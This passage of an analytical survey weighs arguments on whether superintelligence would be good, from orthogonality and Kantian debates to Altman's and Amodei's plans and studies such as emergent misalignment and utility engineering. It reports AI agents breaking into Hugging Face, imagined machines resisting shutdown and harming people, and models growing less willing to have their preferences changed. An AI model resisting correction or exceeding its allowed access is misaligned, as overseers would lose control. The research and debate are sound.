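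This argument derives morality from consistency, so it may not need moral facts that exist independently of any agent. Very roughly, modern Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard argue that a person who treats her own goals as worth pursuing must see some worth in her capacity to choose goals. Other people have the same capacity, so she would be inconsistent if she saw no worth in theirs. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a tyrant like Caligula could be fully consistent and want as much suffering in the world as possible. If he wants it for everyone, including himself, it is hard to find a contradiction in his view.

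Chalmers has doubts of his own. Intelligence might not bring rationality with it, or Kant's kind of rationality might have morality built in, so that a machine could be brilliant without being rational in Kant's sense. Even if intelligence does shape values, it need not make them moral. Very intelligent minds might all come to love mathematics above everything else and be indifferent to people. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view.

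But Chalmers also warns that writers on AI tend to assume Hume's picture, in which a system's goals are separate from its reasoning, without defending it. He accepts that such systems are possible, at least limited ones. He does not think it obvious that every AI system will be built this way, that human minds are, or that this is a good way to build an intelligent machine.

On the Kantian view, a machine that rejects values it finds irrational might reject the ones its makers installed to protect people, which should also make an optimist uneasy. This does no harm if Kant was right that intelligence improves values, because better values replace the old ones. But if intelligence changes values without improving them, people lose their main means of control.

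### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, builds an optimistic argument from assumptions that he thinks Bostrom shares. The first is that programmers could not write down a complicated goal in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether simulated paperclips or ones 20 nanometres long count, and whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody who might use it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that makes them is much less threatening.

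Programmers cannot answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn its final goal. But learning requires a standard of success. If the machine revises its goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was apparently its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this puzzle Hume's dilemma.

Petersen suggests that the standard for revising a goal is coherence, meaning how well all of an agent's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence can guide a revision without being a goal itself. For example, a machine that finds its goal both requires and rules out very small paperclips has to change something. Petersen thinks people do much the same when they work out what they really want. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, and it is hard to say whether he changed his final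 goal or discovered what his vague goal of being happy required.

A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its own future selves. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who developed Parfit's case of indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

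The boundary between a future self and somebody else is blurry for software, because a program can copy itself, swap memories with other programs, and hand its work to a successor. Petersen argues that a machine with a long project will treat its copies, these other programs, and its successors as carrying on its purpose. It will then see that it is carrying on the purpose of its designers, who wanted paperclips for holding paper. The designers' purposes aren't sharply separate from everyone else's either, so the machine will try to fit the goals of all people, and perhaps all creatures, into one coherent whole. Petersen says that reasoning this way plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

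Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from a machine's successors back to its designers. A machine has an obvious reason to care whether its successors share its goal, since they will help achieve it, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A woman can understand why her parents raised her to take over the farm, and admit that their hopes shaped hers, yet still move to the city without contradicting herself. Petersen could reply that a machine still working out its goal has no settled goal to put ahead of people's goals. But then it has no settled reason to include people's goals either, and leaving them out is a much simpler way to be coherent than reconciling billions of conflicting goals.

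He also admits that if programmers could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn, and people "would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical at about 30%, and describes his argument as the best story he can come up with while playing devil's advocate. His figure does not imply a 70% chance of disaster, because a machine that would not become good automatically might still be good by design.

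### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, try to show that the standard argument for fearing superintelligence contains a mistake, though they do not try to show that superintelligence would be good. As they reconstruct the argument, its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could bring about the end of humanity.

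They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. A machine that escapes human control would need *general intelligence*, the kind people have but more of it, including the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding means to a goal that someone else has set.

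Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a far more powerful version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Writers who fear AI expect such a machine to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it can reason about things outside the game, such as robbing banks, it seems arbitrary to assume that it could not reason about ethics too.

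Häggström replies that a superintelligent Go player could consider any moral idea that a person can. But considering an idea is different from accepting it, and a more intelligent mind is less likely to accept false ideas, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "worse" means "fewer games won", killing everyone is not worse when the number of wins stays the same. If "worse" means "more suffering", the machine may agree that killing everyone is worse and do it anyway, because its goal is to win.

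So the ability to question a goal does not determine what replaces it. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, the machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Häggström does describe a case where a paperclip maker would switch goals. A stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it does, the stronger machine will give it a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker accepts only because this means more paperclips.

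The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not stop valuing paperclips and adopt a more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that if a machine did so, its goal had only ever been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is false if moral truths can motivate any intelligent mind.

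The general in Müller and Cannon's example gives their argument little support, because she changes her mind about battles but never about wanting to win the war. Armstrong's oracle, a separate superintelligence that only answers questions, is also a problem for them. It could understand ethics perfectly and advise a simpler machine with a fixed goal, so the two together would have general intelligence but no tendency to revise the goal. Still, Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, and anyone who expects a humanlike machine never to do this needs to explain why.

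Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the machine reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If moral truth compels every intelligent mind, the point always ends up in the same place. There could also be a few resting places, or none. Müller and Cannon give reasons to expect the point to move, but the change need not be an improvement, since some people who rethought their lives have become aid workers and others have become terrorists.

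### Values built into intelligence

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, that an intelligent mind would need a rich set of values. His argument rests on what AI researchers call the frame problem, the impossibility of checking every chain of events that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. Outside chess, the number of things that could happen next is unlimited.

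Something therefore has to pick out the few possibilities worth thinking about, and in animals, values do this. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it swallows enough poison to die. Heylighen thinks that a machine with a single fixed goal and no other values would have more possibilities to consider than it could handle. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to plan for termites, rust and meteorites, and for the ways a remedy for one makes another worse.

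Such values need not be good. Heylighen himself says that natural selection favours selfishness and produces animals that treat others as rivals, and he traces wars, coups and the human love of status to the same source. If a superintelligence evolved as animals did, his theory would be a reason to fear it.

He is optimistic about current AI systems because they did not evolve in this way. Large language models learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of human writing, and they do not have to keep themselves alive. They have what he calls "acquired preferences", which come from that writing and from people's ratings of their answers. He argues that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

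This reassurance comes from what the models learned, so it does not apply to every trained system. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned which moves to consider by playing against itself. This filter let it handle the enormous number of possible games, but it had nothing to do with right and wrong. Heylighen could answer that a filter for a board game is useless elsewhere, but a machine that learned from success at thousands of practical tasks might acquire a broad sense of what works and no sense of what is decent. He also warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because the copies that spread best would survive and might come to compete with people for electricity. He is defending a particular way of making machines, and a more intelligent machine made in another way might have much worse values.

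### The Meta-Golden Rule

Another argument for optimism, which doesn't depend on moral truths, is that intelligent agents would see that treating others well is in their own interest. Its most interesting form is a rule that Vinge, in his 1993 paper, attributed to Good and called the Meta-Golden Rule: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it. He thought the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said most of his friends did not believe it because the benefit of following it is so hard to state in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

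The ordinary golden rule works partly because people can return favours and take revenge. People could do little of either to a superintelligence, so its reward for kindness would have to come from somewhere else, such as a still more powerful mind that looked at how it had treated people. Let *c* be the cost to the machine of treating people well, *B* the benefit of good treatment by a superior, and *q* the probability of meeting a superior that bases its treatment on the machine's record. Kindness pays if

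*q* × *B* > *c*.

If a superintelligence valued good treatment by a superior 1,000 times as much as the resources needed to be kind to people, kindness would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning that treatment. Looking after people might take few of its resources, and it could not easily rule out a stronger machine in the future or an older civilisation elsewhere.

The most powerful mind, if it knows its position, gains nothing from following the rule. The mind just below it can work this out and so expects no reward for being kind, and the same reasoning continues down to the machine that deals with people. The rule holds only if minds are unsure where they rank, or if some of them are kind for other reasons. A superior mind might also reward something quite different from kindness, such as ruthless efficiency, and the machine would have little evidence about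 which of these it would reward.

Vinge also suggested that if people could follow the rule themselves, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is. The evidence so far is mixed. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, even though animals can do nothing in return, but people also keep billions of animals in factory farms.

Chalmers cites Robin Hanson's argument that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share human values. Agents who want different things can often live together under common rules. But Chalmers replies that a machine much more powerful than people, with very different values, would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

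### Whether moral truths would favour people

If a superintelligence found moral truths and acted on them, the result would be good by definition, but it might not be good for people. Chalmers distinguishes between what is good from the point of view of particular people and what is good impartially. He thinks it would plausibly be bad for people if machines replaced them all, but he sees a case that it would be good impartially, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

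Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, under which everyone should produce as much pleasure, minus suffering, as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are surely not that arrangement, so the machine would take them apart too. Bostrom suggested that if people could still choose the machine's values, they could compromise by keeping the Milky Way for themselves and giving up the other hundred billion or so galaxies to hedonium. But a machine bound to obey the true morality would have no reason to agree.

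Müller and Cannon write that there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might reach this conclusion. They do not advocate extinction, and they note that it might not involve harming anyone. Other moral theories would protect people. If everyone has a right not to be killed, for example, no amount of pleasure elsewhere would justify turning them into hedonium. So the fourth premise depends on which moral theory is true, and philosophers have not settled that.

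The argument from moral truth was attractive because a superintelligence would understand morality better than people do. But a better understanding may well be shocking, so an optimist can't assume that a theory with such horrible results must be false. If a slave owner had built a morally perfect machine, it would have freed his slaves, and he would have concluded that it was broken. People who watched a superintelligence turn against their interests would find it just as hard to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or had the wrong goal.

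## The case that people can steer the transition to a good outcome

Many optimists think that people can build machines that do what people want, and can manage the consequences well enough for life to improve. They do not expect machines to become good simply by becoming intelligent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train and test their systems and on how societies govern them, and that the right choices can make it very small.

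But even if people's choices affect the risk, there might be no choice that makes it small. A driver's choices affect her chance of crossing a frozen lake safely, but if the ice is thin enough, every route is dangerous. Optimists of this kind therefore have to explain which choices would make the risk small and why people would make those choices.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil argued that people would become the superintelligence themselves. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, as Fortune (2026) recounts, he predicted human-level AI in about 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to link brains to computers, and the artificial part of each mind to eventually do most of the thinking. He did not believe that people could control a superintelligence from outside, because it would get around any safeguard a lesser mind designed.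 For a good outcome, he relied on gradual development in an open market, where each new product has to suit customers' values to sell.

This plan works only if the machines stay manageable until the merger. By Kurzweil's dates, machines at or above human level would exist apart from people for about sixteen years. The artificial part of each mind must also keep the person's goals, since a person has little control if an implant does 99% of the thinking and has its own goal. And people who cannot afford the technology, or do not want it, must be safe from those who have it. Vinge reported a reviewer's worry that enhancing human minds would create a "rather sinister elite". He added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced person.

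The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, doubts that a merger of people and machines would last. For a while after computers overtook the best human chess players, a human working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the humans stopped adding anything. If other kinds of work follow chess, people might still merge with machines because they enjoyed it, but their biological part would give them no advantage over machines alone.

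### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the singularity "happens bit by bit", with each new wonder soon becoming routine. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* quotes his forecast that whole classes of jobs will go away while "we'll all get better stuff". He expected people to find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution.

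Altman described a two-step plan for a good outcome. Researchers first have to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. He gave social media feeds as an example of misalignment, because they are very good at keeping people scrolling but work against what those people would want on reflection. Companies and governments then have to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. The plan also assumes that society can adapt as fast as the technology changes.

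Mowshowitz objects that "solve the alignment problem" states a goal but gives no method for reaching it. He also thinks that the two steps conflict, because a superintelligence that each user is free to direct may act against what people collectively want. Altman's answer was that users should have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on. Traffic laws give drivers this kind of freedom, so the plan is not contradictory. But he left open how society would decide on the bounds and how it would enforce them on systems more capable than the police.

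Altman later added to his conditions. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, he said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" around its new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

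Limiting the capability of AI systems requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. But a cap on each system would not limit what many systems could do together, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a swarm of agents.

### Amodei's slower frontier

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called the risks of AI "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. His main prediction was that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in Lockwood's notes). He thought that sharing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort (Stafforini's summary). By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thought it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power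 they were about to receive.

That September he concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down, because AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and he had seen in the Hugging Face attack what a badly aligned swarm would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

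The good outcome then depends on several groups. Outside evaluators need enough access to check whether companies keep their commitments. AI companies in democratic countries have to agree on limits, which may require governments to change the law. Rivals elsewhere have to accept limits too, or stay behind. The research done in the extra time also has to succeed.

President Trump rejected the slowdown and China's leader called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the proposal. The two governments later agreed to hold talks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. This makes it harder to win China's cooperation.

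One careful company is not enough to prevent a disaster. If five companies each have a 95% chance of avoiding one, and their chances are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. Amodei would reply that carefully built AI systems can defend people against careless ones, so one company's failure need not become a disaster for everyone. That depends on defence keeping up with attack.

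Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that people can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it, and never explains how he would find out if it were false. Altman and Amodei both run companies that earn money from AI, which is a reason to want arguments from them as well as assurances. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of such companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed".

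### Power without other people's labour

AI could be dangerous even if engineers solve the alignment problem and every system does what its owner tells it to do. OpenAI warned in a November post that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Obedient AI that people do understand could also be dangerous because of the people who give it orders.

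Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament, but the troops balked and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with obedient machines could replace such people one group at a time. Machines could first run the factories, so that strikes would no longer hurt him, then replace the officials who collect taxes and watch for dissent, and finally the soldiers. He would then no longer depend on anyone who could refuse. His rule might also last far longer than earlier dictatorships, because machines do not grow old and their replacements can be given the same instructions.

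In September 2026 Altman said AI could go very badly in two ways. People might lose control to the machines, or a country or an AI laboratory might end up with too much power, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). The next month he described three possible endgames to employees, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported. In one, a single company uses self-improving AI to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that rivals need. He called this outcome "terrible" and seemed to prefer another, an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, according to the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado. The third was a joint organisation of the leading laboratories.

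Rival companies and countries could keep each other in check, which is one reply to this fear, but only while they are roughly equal. If AI sped up weapons research about tenfold, as Amodei expects it to do for medicine, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

Designers could also build machines that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. But someone would have to decide which orders the machines refuse, and a machine able to resist a dictator might also resist a lawful government trying to correct the machine's mistakes. Ojha explains in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei has also proposed legal protections, including limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and a right for citizens to use AI in dealing with the state. People would have to win these protections while their government still needed its citizens.

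### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose their influence without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this possibility in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight.
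2. AI systems become cheaper and better at this work. Companies that keep people in their jobs, or wait for people to approve decisions, lose business to companies that do not.
3. Wages become a smaller part of the economy. Governments draw more of their revenue from companies that run on AI, and have more reason to please those companies than to please citizens.
4. The companies use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which makes it easier to replace more people. Citizens have less and less with which to resist.

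In this scenario, the result may be one that no owner wants, even if every machine obeys its owner perfectly. A manager who refuses to automate only loses her customers to a competitor.

Countries that depend on oil give some idea of what might happen. A government with enough oil revenue needs little from its citizens, and many such governments give them little say in how they are governed. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the transition if they are in place before it starts.

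Optimists can also point out that most pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments treat them fairly well because they vote. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, people could live comfortably without wages. But votes and shares are only worth something while courts and officials uphold them, and officials who need nothing from citizens have less reason to do so. AI officials that faithfully followed the law would uphold these rights, but then a great deal would depend on who could change the law.

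AI advisers might also help by warning people that they are losing influence. But a company that acted on the warning could still lose to a competitor that ignored it, so people would also need an agreement that binds all the competitors.

The industrial revolution, to which Altman appeals, is less reassuring than it seems because British workers' wages lagged behind their output for decades. In his 2009 paper *Engels' Pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

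Allen's figures are consistent with one another. He also gives a 37% rise in output per worker between 1800 and 1840, which leaves a rise of about 7% for the previous twenty years. By 1840 wages had fallen by about 23% relative to output per worker, since 1.12 ÷ 1.46 is 0.77. They later recovered only part of this loss, and in 1900 were still about 10% lower relative to output than in 1780. This ratio only approximates labour's share of national income, because economists use different price indexes for wages and output. The wage figures are also open to dispute, as Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimated prices differently and found that workers did better in the early decades.

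If Allen is right, the industrial revolution eventually made workers much richer, but many died before that happened. In his account, new technology raised the demand for machinery and buildings, so profits rose first. Owners invested those profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages grew in line with productivity. Wages grew because factories still needed workers. If AI lets machines do every job more cheaply than people can, investing more in machines might not raise anyone's wages.

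### Mistakes that come too fast to correct

Altman wrote in 2025 that society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly", and that people would learn from what went wrong. To correct a mistake, people have to notice the harm, agree on its cause, change a rule and see whether the change works. If the technology changes faster than they can do this, the problem will have changed by the time each new rule takes effect.

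In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His hopes for medicine and his fears for politics both come from the speed of change. If progress everywhere became ten times as fast, a law that took four years to pass would come after forty years' worth of change at today's pace.

Mowshowitz responds to Altman's optimism by arguing that people cannot adapt to something that has killed them. People have to avoid a fatal mistake the first time, even if they recover well from smaller ones. Altman's later support for pacing is a partial concession, since pacing would give society time that he did not ask for in his 2025 essay.

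AI could also help people correct mistakes faster. It can test products for faults, look for early signs of harm, and draft a law in a minute. But a parliament still needs time to argue, and voters need time to see how a law affects them. People could save this time by letting AI systems negotiate and decide for them. Institutions would then depend on people even less, which could make gradual disempowerment worse.

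### Problems that intelligence may not solve

The benefits that justify these risks are uncertain too. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that technology would end pollution, hunger and poverty. Some people have since proposed building AI as fast as possible, despite its energy use, in the hope that superintelligence will fix the climate. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft book chapter, argues that this is a bad bet.

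The draft's main argument is that people have no good reason to think they are close to building a superintelligence that could solve major human problems. The argument rests largely on the weaknesses of AI systems up to about 2024, so it is less secure now than when the draft appeared.

The draft adds that problems like climate change are hard partly because they need coordination on a huge scale. Many countries and companies profit from their own emissions while everyone shares the damage. A solution would have to persuade them to act differently, be morally acceptable to all, and arrive in time at a bearable cost. Such a solution may not exist, no matter how intelligent the machine looking for it is. For example, a machine might work out the best possible treaty but be unable to make anyone sign it.

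But intelligence can sometimes remove the need to coordinate. The owner of a power station that saves £10 million a year by burning coal has a reason to break any climate agreement. She will switch to clean power without an agreement if a new design makes it cheaper than coal. According to the draft, a machine might find a cheap and easy answer, but people are unlikely to build a machine that does so in time.

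The draft also claims that failure is much more likely than success, but this does not follow from a lack of evidence that superintelligence would solve such problems. The practical warning holds without that claim, because extra emissions do known harm now for a benefit that may never come.

### Vinge on good and evil

At the end of his 1993 paper, Vinge supposed that people could have the singularity exactly as they wished. Humans would become their own successors, those who stayed behind would be treated kindly, and lives could last as long as the universe. Even this future made him uneasy, because after a few thousand years a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He thought it resembled both people's happiest dreams and his own worst case, and concluded that the new era is "too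 different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

Vinge's reason was that people developed that frame for separate, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly. Suppose that Anna merges her mind with nine others, and the joint mind later splits into three, each with the memories of all ten people. It is unclear whether Anna has survived, or whether one of the three would be committing assault or self-harm by injuring another. Someone who wants a good outcome for Anna would therefore not know what to hope for.

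If Vinge is right, better forecasts cannot fully settle how likely a good outcome is. Someone might be sure that most people will merge with machines and still not know whether that would be good. But his claim does not cover futures in which machines kill everyone or a dictator tortures prisoners, because those would be ordinary wrongs done to separate minds. Vinge also thought that some kind of ethics would apply in the new era, perhaps including the Meta-Golden Rule, and that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. So people can still try to steer away from clear disasters. They have much less guidance about a future like Kurzweil's, in which the people meant to benefit might no longer exist as separate people.

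## What present AI systems show about capability and values

As AI systems become more capable, their conduct might improve, get worse, or depend mostly on something else, such as how people train them. If sufficiently intelligent systems discover moral truths and act on them, conduct should eventually improve. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with any of these results, because it is about which minds are possible, while experiments on existing systems show only which minds present training methods tend to produce.

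A single capable model that behaves badly would refute the claim that today's level of capability guarantees good conduct. The orthogonality thesis can't be refuted by counting well-behaved models, since somebody might still build a capable one that behaves badly. An optimist can also answer any amount of bad conduct by saying that these systems are not superintelligent yet. The evidence is most useful for estimating how the next systems will behave if companies build them in similar ways.

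A clean test of how capability affects values would vary capability and training separately. Researchers could train larger and larger models on identical data, or keep a model's abilities fixed and change only its training. Commercial models usually differ in both capability and training, so if a newer model behaves better than an older one, the improvement may be due entirely to its makers' extra work on safety training.

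### How bad habits spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of about 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the reply contained a security flaw that it did not mention. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some, for example, recommended that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

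The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The first model seems to have learned something more general, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, according to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The effect appeared in three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), and a single very small addition to a model's weights could cause it. Affected models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a safety test made up only of such requests might miss the problem.

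The damage is uneven, and it depends partly on the model's state before the narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on each test question before this training. The recordings helped to predict how well aligned the answer to that question would be afterwards. They also varied the pace of learning for one narrow task, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. Other work has tried to stop misalignment from spreading beyond the narrow task by penalising a model for moving too far from its original answers.

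These experiments show that conduct can change separately from capability in real systems. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of bad code changed its opinions about people, but did not make it more or less intelligent in any way that would explain the change. However, the results don't fit the idea that a goal is a separate part a programmer can swap without affecting anything else, because training that targeted one habit changed many others.

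Betley's results weaken Thorstad's reassurance that a machine with only slightly wrong goals would threaten no one, because they suggest that a small fault in training can produce a large fault in conduct. They may also offer some hope, since good habits might spread in the same way. Only about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the selected questions were misaligned.

### What larger models prefer

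In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 23 language models of very different ability. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. A "preference" in this study is a pattern in these answers, whether or not the model wants anything in the way a person does.

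The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. When one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent, meaning that they fit into a single ranking.

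More capable models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. Their preferences also carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

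Coherent preferences can be good or bad, and the trends in what the preferences favored were mixed. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects.

| What the researchers measured | How it changed in more capable models |
|---|---|
| Preference for outcomes that give the AI power through force | It fell, though some capable models kept a strong preference |
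| Preference for outcomes that give the AI power without force | It was moderate, with no clear trend |
| Willingness to have its preferences changed in future | It fell |
| Similarity to other models' preferences | It rose |

The falling preference for coercive power is good news, but intelligence may not be the cause. The companies with the most capable models also tend to train them heavily to avoid violence, and the comparison does not separate the effects of capability and training. The models' falling willingness to have their preferences changed agrees with Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. Still, the models only ranked descriptions of a future in which their preferences had changed, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show present models actively resisting such changes.

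The researchers suspect that models are growing more similar because large models are trained on much of the same text. This is a simpler explanation than the convergence that the argument from moral truth predicts. Models could pick up the text's prejudices as easily as its wisdom. GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

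These exchange rates are less reliable than they seem. The researchers calculated them by assuming that the utility of *N* lives is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.3 lives to 1 when *a* is 1, and 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore seem to have an enormous national bias when it only slightly prefers one country. The forced choice adds to the problem because it doesn't let a model rate two lives as equal.

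Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a broader doubt about such methods in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that the results of surveys of language models' cultural values changed a great deal with the format of the questions. This is a reason to distrust any single surprising preference, but it does not rule out the trend towards coherence, which appeared across hundreds of outcomes.

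Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of citizens, with profiles drawn from United States census data, and then trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. The Llama model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, it chose its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. The training therefore changed much of what the model preferred but mostly preserved its tendency to act on its preferences. Because the citizens were simulated, the experiment cannot show that real people would have approved of the result.

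### Recognising that an act is wrong

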